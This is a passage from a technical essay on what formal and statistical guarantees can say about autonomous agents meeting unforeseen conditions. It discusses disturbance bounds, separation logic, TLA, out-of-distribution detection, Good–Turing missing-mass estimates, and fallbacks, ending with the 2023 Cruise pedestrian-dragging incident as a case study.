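With *T* = 1, the program found three rules. Under one of them, when the following car is in square 4, the leader in square 6 and the third car in square 1, the third car must not move to square 5 as the leader moves to square 8. If the third car makes that move, the following car can hand over to its driver at least one step before it could lose sight of the leader. Seshia notes that the method does not scale well to large models, works only where dividing the world into discrete states makes sense, and uses a highly simplified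 sensor model.

### Treat the unknown as a bounded disturbance

Some unlisted things change the effects of the agent's actions. Engineers can represent them all by one unknown quantity and assume a limit on its size. Suppose the cruise-control car brakes at 6 − *w* metres per second squared, where *w* can be anything from 0 to 3. In the worst case, the car brakes at 3 metres per second squared, as it does on the flooded road, and needs 150 metres to stop from 30 metres per second, ignoring reaction time.

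If the car always leaves 150 metres, it will stop in time on a flooded road, on gravel or with a trailer attached, provided that nothing reduces the braking rate by more than 3. The engineers don't need a term for any of these conditions. Motion planners use similar worst-case reasoning when they assume that a pedestrian may be standing behind any parked van. However, the car must leave twice the necessary distance on every dry road. The bound can also be wrong, since the car would need 450 metres on ice that cuts the rate to 1.

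When disturbances are large but rare, a guarantee can assume a limit on their number instead of their size. *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann, 2017) models the system and its environment as two players who move a token around a graph. The system wins if the token's path meets the specification. Occasionally, a disturbance overrides the system's move and sends the token elsewhere. The model does not include a cause or probability for these disturbances. A strategy is *k*-resilient if it wins whenever fewer than *k* disturbances occur.

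In the informal example, a father keeps asking his daughter Alice to fetch water in a clay jug. She can go herself or send one of her brothers.

| Alice's strategy | Possible disturbance | How many she can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Go herself | None | Any number, even infinitely many |
| Send Bob | Her father gets angry that she did not go, which must not happen infinitely often | Any finite number |
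| Send Charlie | He drops the jug and breaks it | None |

The three strategies would be equally good in an ordinary model without disturbances. Neider and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the most resilient strategy from every position, for a wide range of specifications. It repeatedly solves the game without disturbances, so it takes only moderately longer than ordinary synthesis. *Resilient Abstraction-Based Controller Design* (2020) applies the same way of counting to controllers that face occasional large disturbances.

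The guarantees in these papers require a description of where a disturbance can lead, but not of what causes it. In Neider and colleagues' games, every disturbance moves the token to another position in the same graph. A graph that records only a car's speed and the gap ahead has no position for a car that has slid into a ditch.

The flooded road also shows why a limit on the number of disturbances can fail. If the model updates the car's speed once a second, the car slows by 3 metres per second at each update instead of the expected 6. Stopping from 30 metres per second then takes ten updates, so one flood counts as ten disturbances. A strategy designed to tolerate two or three would have no guarantee here.

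### Prove that other things cannot interfere

A disturbance bound is unnecessary for anything that cannot affect the agent. To use this fact in a proof, engineers have to show that the agent and the unlisted thing are separate. Two well-developed theories of software deal with this problem.

The first is separation logic, which Reynolds (2002) describes as a logic for programs that change shared memory. The claim {*p*} *c* {*q*} means that if *p* is true before the command *c* runs, and *c* finishes, then *q* is true afterwards. Suppose *c* stores the number 4 in the memory cell at address *x*, and the cell at address *y* contains 3. Under an older rule of logic, one could conclude that the cell at *y* still contains 3, because *c* does not mention *y*. But if *x* and *y* are the same address, the cell now contains 4.

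Separation logic avoids the mistake with a new kind of "and". The statement *p* ∗ *r* means that *p* and *r* are true of two separate parts of memory. The frame rule is then:

If {*p*} *c* {*q*}, then {*p* ∗ *r*} *c* {*q* ∗ *r*},

provided that *c* does not change any variable in *r*. Here *r* can be any statement about the rest of memory, including data that did not exist when someone proved the claim about *c*. As O'Hearn's 2019 survey, also called *Separation Logic*, explains, a valid claim {*p*} *c* {*q*} also guarantees that *c* never uses existing memory outside the part that *p* describes. The rule's name refers to the frame problem in artificial intelligence, which is how to describe the effects of an action without listing everything it leaves unchanged.

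Suppose the cruise-control program stores the speed limit in one memory cell, and the manufacturer later installs a music player. If the engineers prove a claim about the player that describes only the player's own memory cells, the frame rule shows that the player leaves the speed limit unchanged. The proof about the cruise control doesn't need to mention the player. But the engineers have to either prove such a claim for every program added to the system or provide a barrier that keeps unproved programs out of the cruise control's memory.

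The second theory is the Temporal Logic of Actions, or TLA, which Leslie Lamport designed for describing programs. Lamport's note *Stuttering Steps* (2018) explains one of its principles with the formula *x* + *y* = 1. The formula allows for other variables, such as *z*, which can have any value. Lamport argues that a specification should likewise describe a universe that contains the system and leave everything else in that universe free.

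This is easy to get wrong, as Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, shows with a clock that displays hours and minutes. A natural first attempt is □*Next*, where *Next* means that the minutes advance by one and the hours change when they should. But if the universe also contains a display of seconds, most of its steps change only the seconds. The formula forbids such steps, so it rules out any universe that contains a seconds display, even one on somebody's phone. The corrected formula is

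□(*Next*, or the hours and minutes stay the same).

| Change | First formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 13:05:58 to 13:05:59 | Forbidden | Allowed |
| 13:05:59 to 13:06:00 | Allowed | Allowed |
| A power cut resets 13:06 to 00:00 | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Anything proved from the corrected formula remains true however many other displays, cars or people the universe contains, as long as the hours and minutes change only in the permitted way. The power cut violates the formula even though the formula has no term for electricity. But the corrected formula also allows the clock to stop forever, so engineers who need it to keep running have to add that requirement separately.

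Lamport compares this to an astronomer's description of a planet's orbit, which stays accurate when a small spacecraft flies past. The comparison works because the spacecraft is too light to move the planet noticeably. A passing star could change the orbit enough to make the description inaccurate, even if the formula doesn't include the star.

### From lists of objects to premises about channels

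These techniques all replace a list of objects with a premise about channels, the routes by which things can affect the agent or the outcome. The guarantee can still fail if a novelty acts through a channel the premise leaves out.

| Technique | Premise | Covered without a name | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination of percepts | The cause affects the agent's decisions only through its percepts | A deer that makes `safe` disappear | A fault that changes the agent's program |
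| Property over detected objects | The sensors detect everything the car could hit | A piano | A cable between two laser beams |
| Bounded disturbance | The effect stays within a known size or number | Gravel that lengthens the stopping distance | Ice beyond the bound, or a sideways slide |
| Non-interference | Nothing else can touch the protected part | A music player confined to its own memory | A device that writes directly to all memory |

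The device in the last row is a real concern for seL4, a verified operating system kernel. Some devices can write to memory without going through the processor, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* states that such devices must be absent or must not misbehave, for example by overwriting the kernel. Engineers who want to use such a device have to verify its driver, the software that controls it.

The same document gives an example of a missing channel. One of seL4's proofs shows that secrets do not leak, assuming that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can travel. seL4's developers state that they know this assumption is false. The proof covers storage inside the kernel but not timing, so a program might still learn something by measuring how long an operation takes. The theorem remains valid for the channels in the model.

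The exchange is usually still worthwhile because there are far fewer sensors, actuators and memory connections than things that might appear on a road, and engineers can inspect and test these channels. But they have to find the channels first, and these methods do not prove that engineers have found them all.

### A checklist for "in any environment"

A claim that a guarantee holds "in any environment" may be quite narrow. *Proper Linear-time Specifications of Environment Behaviors in Nondeterministic Planning and Reactive Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) defines an environment as a function that takes the history so far and returns values for a fixed, finite set of yes-or-no variables, so "every environment" means every such function. If the variables are the cruise-control agent's four percepts, these functions can produce every possible sequence of the sixteen sets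 of percepts, but none can return a fifth percept.

Aminof and colleagues also show that some assumptions do not properly describe an environment, because satisfying them would require knowledge of the future. One example is the assumption "if the car ever accelerates, the road is clear from the start". A drive on a blocked road satisfies this assumption if the car never accelerates. But an environment guaranteed to satisfy it could not start with a blocked road, because the car might accelerate later. Two assumptions that are each acceptable can also combine into one that is not, so engineers should check the whole list together.

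The table below applies a checklist to one claim about the cruise-control agent: "In any environment, whenever the agent accelerates, it believes it is at a safe distance." The proof covers every combination of percepts.

| Question | Answer for this claim |
|---|---|
| What exactly does "any" range over? | Every sequence of the sixteen sets of percepts |
| Is the guarantee about the agent's choices, the things it detects or the world? | Its choices |
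| What could be present without changing the sensor readings? | Water on the road |
| How large or frequent can disturbances be, and where do the limits come from? | The proof sets no limit on changes in the percepts, but the calculation of `safe` relies on a fixed braking rate |
| What could affect the agent by another route? | A fault that alters the program or its memory |
| Could an environment keep the assumptions whatever the agent does? | Yes, because the claim makes no assumption about which percepts arrive |
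| If a premise fails, can the agent detect this in time to respond? | Not if the premise is that the brakes work at the fixed rate |
| Would an agent that did nothing also satisfy the guarantee? | Yes, a car that never accelerates satisfies it |

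## Statistical guarantees about things never seen before

A proof that covers every sequence of percepts doesn't establish how often a car will meet something its model has no term for, or whether the car will detect it. Statisticians have studied both problems, mostly for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs such as photographs into categories. They estimate the *missing mass*, the total probability of all the kinds of thing that nobody has observed yet. They also develop methods for detecting an *alien*, an instance of a category absent from the classifier's training data, such as a moose shown to a program trained only on cars and pedestrians.

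### Detecting aliens at a guaranteed rate

*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) starts from a survey of freshwater insects. A program trained on certain species will also receive specimens of other species and wrongly classify them as those it was trained on. The scientists would like an alarm for, say, 95 per cent of these unfamiliar specimens, with few false alarms, because a person has to examine each flagged specimen.

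The method needs two sets of data. The clean set contains only familiar species. The contaminated set is unlabelled, and a fraction α of it consists of aliens. An anomaly detector trained on the clean set gives every insect a score, with higher scores for stranger ones. Let *F*<sub>0</sub>(*x*), *F*<sub>a</sub>(*x*) and *F*<sub>m</sub>(*x*) be the fractions of familiar insects, aliens and contaminated data that score *x* or less. The contaminated data are a mixture, so

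*F*<sub>m</sub>(*x*) = (1 − α)*F*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) + α*F*<sub>a</sub>(*x*),

and therefore

*F*<sub>a</sub>(*x*) = (*F*<sub>m</sub>(*x*) − (1 − α)*F*<sub>0</sub>(*x*)) / α.

This recovers the distribution of the aliens' scores without any labelled aliens. The algorithm estimates *F*<sub>m</sub> and *F*<sub>0</sub> from the two sets, picks the highest threshold at which the estimated *F*<sub>a</sub> is at most a chosen *q*, and raises an alarm for every score above it.

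Suppose that α is 0.1, and that 90 per cent of the clean set and 82 per cent of the contaminated set score 7 or less. Then *F*<sub>a</sub>(7) = (0.82 − 0.9 × 0.9)/0.1 = 0.1. A threshold of 7 would catch 90 per cent of the aliens and raise false alarms for 10 per cent of the familiar insects.

Dividing by α makes rare aliens expensive to deal with. If a sampling error turned the 82 per cent into 82.5, the estimate of *F*<sub>a</sub>(7) would rise from 0.1 to 0.15. With α at 0.01, the same half-point error would shift the estimate by 50 percentage points. Liu and colleagues prove that the threshold catches at least a fraction 1 − *q* − ε of the aliens, with probability at least 1 − δ, if each set contains more than

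½ ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)²

samples. For an error ε of 0.05 and a confidence of 95 per cent, this gives:

| Aliens in the contaminated set | Samples needed in each set |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 7,900 |
| 20% | About 71,000 |
| 10% | About 315,000 |
| 1% | About 35 million |

If *q* is also 0.05, this many samples guarantee that the algorithm detects at least 90 per cent of the aliens.

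The bound is very cautious. Liu and colleagues tested the algorithm on artificial data with nine coordinates per point, where aliens have unusual values in three or four coordinates. They ran every setting 100 times, and the table shows the average results for a target of detecting 98 per cent of aliens. The last column gives the sample size the theorem requires for the detection rate that 95 of the 100 runs reached.

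| Aliens | Samples in each set | Aliens detected | False alarms | Samples the theorem requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 71.0% | 3.3% | 250,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 93.2% | 6.5% | 6.4 million |
| 10% | 10,000 | 97.5% | 8.8% | 860,000 |
| 20% | 10,000 | 97.7% | 5.1% | 670,000 |

On six standard real datasets, with a target of 95 per cent, the false-alarm rate ranged from 3.6 to 26.9 per cent. It was higher for images, especially handwritten digits, where the detector was trained on 1, 3 and 7 and did not distinguish the other digits well.

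The guarantee has two important premises. First, engineers must know α or a close upper limit on it. When Liu and colleagues overstated α by one percentage point or less, the detection rate rose by 1 to 5 points, but the false-alarm rate rose by up to 34 points. Second, future aliens must come from the same distribution as those in the contaminated set, though their frequency may change. This is reasonable for insects in a stream. Liu and colleagues say it is not appropriate when an adversary chooses the aliens. It would also fail for a car that encounters a flood if its contaminated data contain mattresses and escaped cows but no floods.

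A useless anomaly detector still meets the detection rate, but only by raising many false alarms. If aliens and familiar inputs have the same distribution of scores, a threshold that catches 95 per cent of the aliens also flags 95 per cent of the familiar inputs. The flooded road is an example for any detector limited to the cruise-control agent's four percepts.

### When detection is impossible to learn

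Often there is no contaminated set, and an algorithm has to learn from familiar examples alone. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies when this is possible. They consider a collection of possible situations, each with one distribution of familiar inputs and one of aliens. They call detection *learnable* for that collection if a single algorithm approaches the lowest achievable error in every situation as its training set grows.

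If the collection includes every possible situation, detection is not learnable, because familiar and alien inputs can overlap. Suppose a dark patch in a photograph of a road might be a shadow, which is familiar, or spilled tar, which is alien. The best policy is to treat such patches as shadows if tar is rare and to raise an alarm if it is common. The training photographs contain no tar, so they are the same in both cases, and a detector cannot learn from them which policy is right.

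The formal argument uses a condition that Fang and colleagues prove necessary. If α is now the fraction of aliens among the inputs the detector will receive, then for every α,

lowest error on the mixture = (1 − α) × lowest error on familiar inputs + α × lowest error on aliens.

The right side of the condition is zero because a detector that never raises an alarm makes no errors on familiar inputs, and one that always raises an alarm makes no errors on alien inputs. When the two kinds of input overlap, every detector makes some errors on the mixture, so the left side is greater than zero and the condition fails.

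Removing the overlap is not enough either. For detectors built from fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The cruise-control agent has only sixteen possible sets of percepts, so a detector could record every set that arrives in training and raise an alarm for any other. It would still miss the flood, because the flood produces a set that the detector has already recorded.

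Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach less pessimistic results by relaxing the definition of learnability so that some situations may need far more training data than others.

| What engineers assume about the two kinds of input | Learnable in this weaker sense? |
|---|---|
| They do not overlap | Not in general |
| A gap wider than some known distance τ separates them | Yes |
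| They do not overlap, and the probability density of one kind varies smoothly | Yes |
| They do not overlap, and the familiar inputs fill a convex region (one without dents or holes) | Not in two or more dimensions, unless the familiar inputs also have a probability density |

For the case with a gap, the method is simple enough to do by hand. The detector accepts an input only if it could not be an alien in any situation consistent with the training data, so it accepts everything within τ of a training example. Suppose a sensor rates tyre grip from 0 to 1, τ is 0.05, and the training readings were 0.72, 0.78 and 0.85. The detector accepts readings from 0.67 to 0.90 and raises an alarm at 0.40. It never misses an alien, and its false alarms become rarer as more training readings fill in the familiar range. However, engineers have to know τ, which depends on how much aliens differ from familiar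 inputs, before they have seen any aliens.

The choice of measurements also matters. Many practical detectors reuse a classifier trained on the familiar categories, and raise an alarm if it is uncertain or if its internal features, the numbers it computes from an image, are far from those seen in training. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this design is fundamentally flawed, because a classifier can learn to distinguish cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs. They trained a classifier on those first three categories, then measured how far the features of dog images were from those seen in training. The probability that a random dog image was farther away than a random image from a familiar category was 0.537, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

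They also trained a separate program on labelled examples of both familiar and alien features, an advantage no real detector has. On difficult sets of images, even this program could not clearly separate the two. Selecting the most useful features for one set of aliens improved detection of that set but worsened detection of others. A good result on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on other kinds of aliens.

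### Perception that can name more things

Vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text, can name objects outside any fixed list of categories. Such a model might report "water on the road" to a car whose engineers never thought of floods. Liu, Robertson and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents*, mention research that uses CLIP, one such model, to detect objects from unfamiliar categories without training examples for the task. They also argue that after detecting a new object, an agent must describe it in terms of what it already knows before it can choose a response. For instance, if the object looks like a pig, a car might react as it would to a pig.

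For a verified agent, that description has to use the terms of the proof. The cruise-control agent cannot receive the phrase "water on the road", so engineers would need a rule to turn the phrase into the presence or absence of `safe`. They could list the names that should remove `safe`, but an unlisted name, such as "sinkhole", would have no effect. They could instead list harmless names and remove `safe` for everything else, which would cover the sinkhole but also stop the car from accelerating near an unlisted balloon.

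The second rule is an improvement, and the engineers don't need to redo the proof about the agent's decisions, because it already covers the removal of `safe` at any moment. But a conclusion about the actual road now needs the premise that the model reports water whenever there is enough of it to matter. Engineers can state and test this premise, though a wet road and a flooded one may look alike in a photograph. If they also want the car to drive safely on the wet road, not just avoid accelerating, better perception isn't enough. They need to put the reduced braking rate into the stopping-distance formula and write a new proof.

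### Estimating how much remains unseen

The standard estimate of the missing mass is remarkably simple. I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. It is

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations).

The Good–Turing estimate comes from leaving out each of *n* observations in turn and checking whether its kind appears among the other *n* − 1. The kind is new compared with the others only if it was seen exactly once in the full set. The fraction of left-out observations whose kind is new is the estimate of how often something new arrives.

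The algebra agrees. If kind *j* has probability *p*<sub>j</sub>, the chance that *n* − 1 independent observations all miss it is (1 − *p*<sub>j</sub>)<sup>*n*−1</sup>, so the expected missing mass after *n* − 1 observations is

Σ *p*<sub>j</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>j</sub>)<sup>*n*−1</sup>.

The expected number of kinds seen exactly once in *n* observations is Σ *n* *p*<sub>j</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>j</sub>)<sup>*n*−1</sup>. Dividing by *n* gives the same sum.

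Suppose a car manufacturer picks 10,000 one-minute clips at random from a year of driving, and a person labels the most important obstacle in each. If 20 kinds of obstacle appear exactly once, the estimated probability that the next clip shows a new kind is 20/10,000, or 0.2 per cent.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a bound on the error for any finite number of independent observations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true missing mass differs from the estimate by at most

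1/*n* + 2.42 √(ln(4/δ)/*n*).

For 10,000 clips and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is about 5.1 percentage points, so the manufacturer can guarantee only that the missing mass is below 5.3 per cent. With a million clips and the same estimate, the limit falls to about 0.7 per cent. Reducing the margin to 0.1 percentage points would take about 26 million clips.

The typical error is smaller. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the average squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is at most 0.617/*n* for any distribution. For 10,000 clips, the typical error is therefore at most 0.8 percentage points. The paper also shows that no estimator can guarantee an average squared error below 1/(4*n*), which corresponds to a typical error of 0.5 percentage points here, so a better formula would not help much.

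These are absolute errors, which may not be good enough for very rare events. If every kind in the clips appeared at least twice, the estimate would be zero. If the true value were one in 100,000, the absolute error would be tiny. But if that were the chance of a surprise on each journey, a fleet making a million journeys a day would have about ten surprises daily. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, prove that no method can learn the missing mass to within a given percentage of its true value for every distribution.

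Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2018), in *On consistent estimation of the missing mass*, give a simpler proof of this result. They also note that the Good–Turing estimate does become accurate in relative terms if the probabilities of the rarer kinds fall off slowly, roughly as a power law. In that case, many rare kinds always remain to be found, and the number of kinds seen once is a good indication of how many. Engineers would need a reason to believe that road hazards follow this pattern, and the hazards they have already seen are only partial evidence for it.

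### Software tests and driving logs

Marcel Böhme, who studies software testing, has applied species statistics to fuzzing, which looks for faults in a program by feeding it large numbers of random inputs. The inputs are the observations, and the "species" can be paths through the code. If 30 paths are each followed only once in a million random inputs, the estimated chance that the next input follows a new path is 30 in a million. This is also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a fault on an untested path.

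The estimate applies to inputs from the same source. Many fuzzers concentrate on inputs similar to those that have already reached new code, which changes the distribution during the test. The people who later use the software will also supply inputs that differ from the fuzzer's.

One observation can also contain several new things. A test input may run many pieces of code, and a minute of driving may include a cyclist, a fallen branch and a broken traffic light. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (2019) extends the method to this case, where the missing mass is the expected number of new features in the next observation. Its confidence interval is valid for any sample size and can be computed from just the total number of features seen, the number seen once and the number seen twice.

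Driving data raise a further problem because neighbouring minutes resemble each other. If the manufacturer had used consecutive clips, one hour-long flood could appear in 60 of them. Floods would then count as a kind seen 60 times and would not add to the number of kinds seen once, although the car had met only one flood. Picking clips at random from many journeys makes this less likely.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a kind. A moose is new if the labels include "deer" and "cow", but not if the only label is "large animal". *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) uses distances instead of categories. It estimates the probability that the next observation will be further than *r* from all those seen so far. The estimate is the fraction of past observations that are further than *r* from every other one. Engineers must then choose *r* and a measure of distance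 instead of a list of labels.

Any statistical estimate of novelty can reflect only differences that the records contain. If the manufacturer kept only the cruise-control agent's percepts, a year of driving would include every set of percepts that the road normally produces, and the estimate would fall to nearly zero. It would be correct about percepts but give no information about floods. To count floods, the person who labels the clips needs a richer vocabulary than the agent's.

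### Why a low missing mass does not mean low risk

The missing mass is a probability and does not measure harm. The estimate is the same whether an unseen kind is an inflatable toy or a collapsed bridge. If *h*<sub>j</sub> is the harm that kind *j* would cause, the expected harm from unseen kinds in the next observation is the sum of *p*<sub>j</sub>*h*<sub>j</sub> over those kinds. With a missing mass of *M* and a worst possible harm of *H*, this sum is at most *M* × *H*. This bound is useful for a slow delivery robot, whose worst collision might bruise an ankle. For a car at motorway speed, *H* includes many deaths, so even a small *M* may leave too much risk.

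The estimate also fails when the world changes. A sample from before electric scooters became common would contain none, and more clips from the same years would not help. A sample taken in summer can give a very low estimate that is valid for summer but wrong in January. To use an old estimate in a new city or season, engineers have to assume that the mixture of hazards is the same, which the count cannot confirm.

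### A place for the unnamed category

Estimates of the missing mass can also help a classifier handle individual objects. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of possible labels and guarantees that the set contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. The ordinary version assumes that all labels have appeared in the data. In one of the paper's examples, half of all new objects have a new label, so sets designed to contain the true label 90 per cent of the time do so at most 50 per cent of the time.

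Their remedy is a "joker", a symbol that stands for every label not yet seen. The method first tests the hypothesis that the object is of a new kind. If *M*<sub>1</sub> kinds have appeared once in *n* labelled examples, the simplest version of the test calculates

(*M*<sub>1</sub> + 1) / (*n* + 1),

which is almost exactly the Good–Turing estimate. If this number is no higher than a chosen limit, the set can omit the joker. With 1,000 examples, 40 kinds seen once and a limit of 0.05, the result is 41/1,001, or about 0.041, so the joker is unnecessary.

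With 80 kinds seen once, the result is 0.081 and the set includes the joker. A refined version of the test also uses the object's appearance, counting only those of the 80 examples that look at least as much like the common categories as the new object does. If 20 examples qualify, the result is 21/1,001, or 0.021, and the set can omit the joker for this object.

The guarantee requires the data to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, so it fails if the mixture of objects changes over time. It is also an average over all objects. In the example with 40 kinds seen once, the simple test always omits the joker, so the classifier misses every new kind it meets, but it can still be right 90 per cent of the time because new kinds make up only about 4 per cent of objects. The guarantee by Liu and colleagues for insects applies to the aliens themselves, which is closer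 to what a safety engineer needs, but it requires contaminated data and a limit on α.

Xie and colleagues also propose using the data to decide how to divide the permitted 10 per cent of errors between the parts of the method. They acknowledge that this could in theory invalidate the guarantee, although it worked in their experiments.

### Looking for actions one doesn't know about

An agent may also lack terms for some of its own actions. Halpern and colleagues model this with an "explore" action, where *D*(*j*, *t*) is the probability that the *t*-th attempt to explore reveals a new action, given that *j* actions remain undiscovered and all earlier attempts have failed.

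How *D* changes with *t* depends on the search. Someone looking for the power button on a phone has less surface left to check after each failure, so the probability rises. In the search for a mathematical proof, each failure may make the searcher doubt more that a proof exists, so the probability falls. If each attempt is a random test from a fixed set of possibilities, the probability stays the same.

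Halpern and colleagues prove that the agent can learn to act almost as well as possible if the sum *D*(1, 1) + *D*(1, 2) + *D*(1, 3) + … is infinite, and they provide an algorithm for doing so. No algorithm can guarantee near-optimal behaviour if the sum is finite, no attempt is certain to succeed, and the missing action would improve the agent's results.

Their example makes the agent's task look easy. There is one situation and two actions. The agent knows one action, which earns *r*<sub>1</sub>, and it knows that the other earns a higher reward *r*<sub>2</sub>. It just doesn't know what the other action is. Let *D*(1, *t*) = 1/(*t* + 1)², so the first attempt succeeds with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/9, and so on. The chance that *t* attempts all fail is

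(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9) … (1 − 1/(*t* + 1)²).

Each factor 1 − 1/*k*² equals ((*k* − 1)/*k*) × ((*k* + 1)/*k*). When one multiplies the factors together, nearly everything cancels, and what remains is

(*t* + 2) / (2(*t* + 1)).

This is always greater than one half, so the agent's chance of finding the action is at most one half, however long it searches. Its expected reward is therefore at most (*r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub>)/2. The table compares this search with one where *D*(1, *t*) = 1/(*t* + 1), whose sum over *t* is infinite.

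| Attempts | Chance of success if *D* = 1/(*t* + 1)² | Chance of success if *D* = 1/(*t* + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 75% |
| 10 | 45.5% | 90.9% |
| 99 | 49.5% | 99% |
| No limit | 50% | 100% |

The theorem also tells the agent when it can stop exploring, even if it doesn't know how many actions there are. With *N* possible situations and a permitted failure probability δ, the agent explores in each situation until the sum of *D*(1, *t*) reaches ln(4*N*/δ). For example, with one situation, a δ of 0.05 and a constant 1 per cent chance of discovering an action on each attempt, this takes 439 attempts. The chance of having missed an available action is then below 1.25 per cent. If the sum grows very slowly, the time needed can grow exponentially.

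The weak point is that the agent must be given *D*. Halpern and colleagues treat *D* as the agent's subjective probability, and consider it reasonable to assume a constant chance when the possible actions are finite and well understood, as with a helicopter's controls. But nobody has a similar basis for estimating how hard it is to discover a category they have never thought of. The model also assumes that exploring does not change the agent's situation, which is true of thinking about a chess move but not of trying new manoeuvres on a motorway.

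### Learning a missing variable from an expert

In *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, Innes and Lascarides (2019) replace random discovery with expert advice. Their agent starts without some of the actions and variables it needs, and an expert who knows the whole problem watches it. If the agent does badly enough for long enough, the expert names a better action for the latest step. The expert doesn't describe the situation in full, since that could involve many variables the agent has no terms for.

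Conflicting advice can then reveal a missing variable. Applied to the two roads, the method would work like this:

1. On the dry road, with `safe` present, the expert advises the car to keep its speed.
2. On the flooded road, also with `safe` present, the expert advises it to brake.
3. In the car's vocabulary, the two situations are identical, so the advice appears contradictory.
4. The car asks which variable had different values on the two occasions.
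5. The expert answers "water on the road", and the car adds this variable to its model.

The agent also asks for a missing variable when situations it cannot tell apart give different rewards. After each discovery, it carries over what it has already learned.

Innes and Lascarides prove that the agent's average loss, compared with the best possible behaviour, eventually falls within the expert's tolerance, however little the agent knew at the start. The proof requires, among other conditions, that the expert is never wrong and that, for every variable, there are two situations that differ only in that variable and have different best actions.

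They tested the method on two standard problems. In the smaller one, a robot has to fetch coffee, and it starts with one of the four actions and one of the six variables. In the larger one, which has 774,144 combinations of state and action, a factory agent has to shape, paint and join parts. The agents learned near-optimal behaviour in both, and learned faster when they kept their earlier knowledge.

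When the expert was more tolerant, the coffee robot typically never learned that it could pick up an umbrella, because staying dry improved its results only slightly. This tolerance can be dangerous because it applies to average loss, so an expert might stay silent about a variable that matters a great deal, but only once in ten thousand drives. The method also assumes that the agent can observe a variable once it has learned of it. A car without a water sensor could learn about flooding and still be unable to tell a flooded road from a dry one.

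## What to do once novelty has been found

An agent that detects something new while driving has to act within seconds. Suppose the car that estimates its own braking rate is travelling at 30 metres per second when it measures a rate of 3 metres per second squared, although its engineers assumed at least 6. The car has four broad options.

| Response | On the flooded road | Advantage | Requirement |
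|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or hand over | Brake to a standstill, or pass control to the driver | The car need not know what has changed | A safe place to stop, or an alert driver |
| Continue under a weaker guarantee | Drive on, and limit how far it can overshoot its stopping point | The journey continues | A measure of how far the world departs from the assumption |
| Amend the assumption and plan again | Replace 6 with 3, and slow to 21 metres per second so that 75 metres are again enough to stop | The car regains its full guarantee, under the new assumption | A description of the change in the existing vocabulary, and time to compute |
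| Learn a new term | Add "water on the road" to the model and learn how to drive on it | The car is better prepared for the next flood | A sensor that responds to water, and room to experiment |

If an agent detects something strange but cannot describe it, stopping is the only one of these responses it can use. Weakening the guarantee or amending the assumption requires a description, so both work better when an assumption is broken than when the model lacks a term. If the agent detects nothing, as in the car with four percepts, it has no reason to choose any of them.

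### A fallback has assumptions too

A fallback is a simpler behaviour, such as stopping, that an agent switches to when its normal guarantee no longer applies. Any guarantee about the fallback also depends on assumptions, and the event that triggers the fallback can break those assumptions too.

| Fallback | What it assumes | A trigger that breaks the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | The tyres grip and nobody is close behind | The monitor reports poor grip |
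| Hand over to the driver | The driver is alert and will act safely | The driver accelerates when it is unsafe |
| Pull over | The car's path is clear | The car has just hit someone |

The second row applies to the crash that Ferrando and colleagues simulated, where the driver who would take over after the alarm was the one who had caused it. Handing over control also takes time. Bloem and colleagues describe a method that alerts a human operator at least a set number of steps before a failure could occur. To avoid needless alarms, it checks whether the environment is behaving in a way that would force a failure.

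The incident in the third row happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian, and a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, which was owned by General Motors, then ran into her. The taxi pulled forward with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with injuries. According to Cruise, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, stating in part that Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

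Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators and the media, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Neither firm was a disinterested party. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and General Motors. The published version of the technical analysis is redacted (Koopman, 2024).

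Exponent's findings concern what the car registered at two stages. Before the human-driven car hit the pedestrian, the taxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked her, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. The errors came later. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three of them:

- The car failed to detect where the woman was.
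- It misidentified which part of the car had hit her.
- It was wrong about its own position.

Because of these errors, the car continued instead of making an emergency stop.

The car had terms for pedestrians, the location of an impact and its own position, but its values for all three were wrong. One can therefore see this novelty as a failed assumption about the accuracy of the car's sensing. If Cruise's engineers had written that assumption down, this was assumption-violating novelty. Otherwise, it breached an unstated assumption.

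But the most important fact was that a person was under the car. If the software could represent pedestrians around the car but not beneath it, its description of the scene would be the same whether she was underneath or had moved out of range. Her being under the car would then be out-of-vocabulary novelty.

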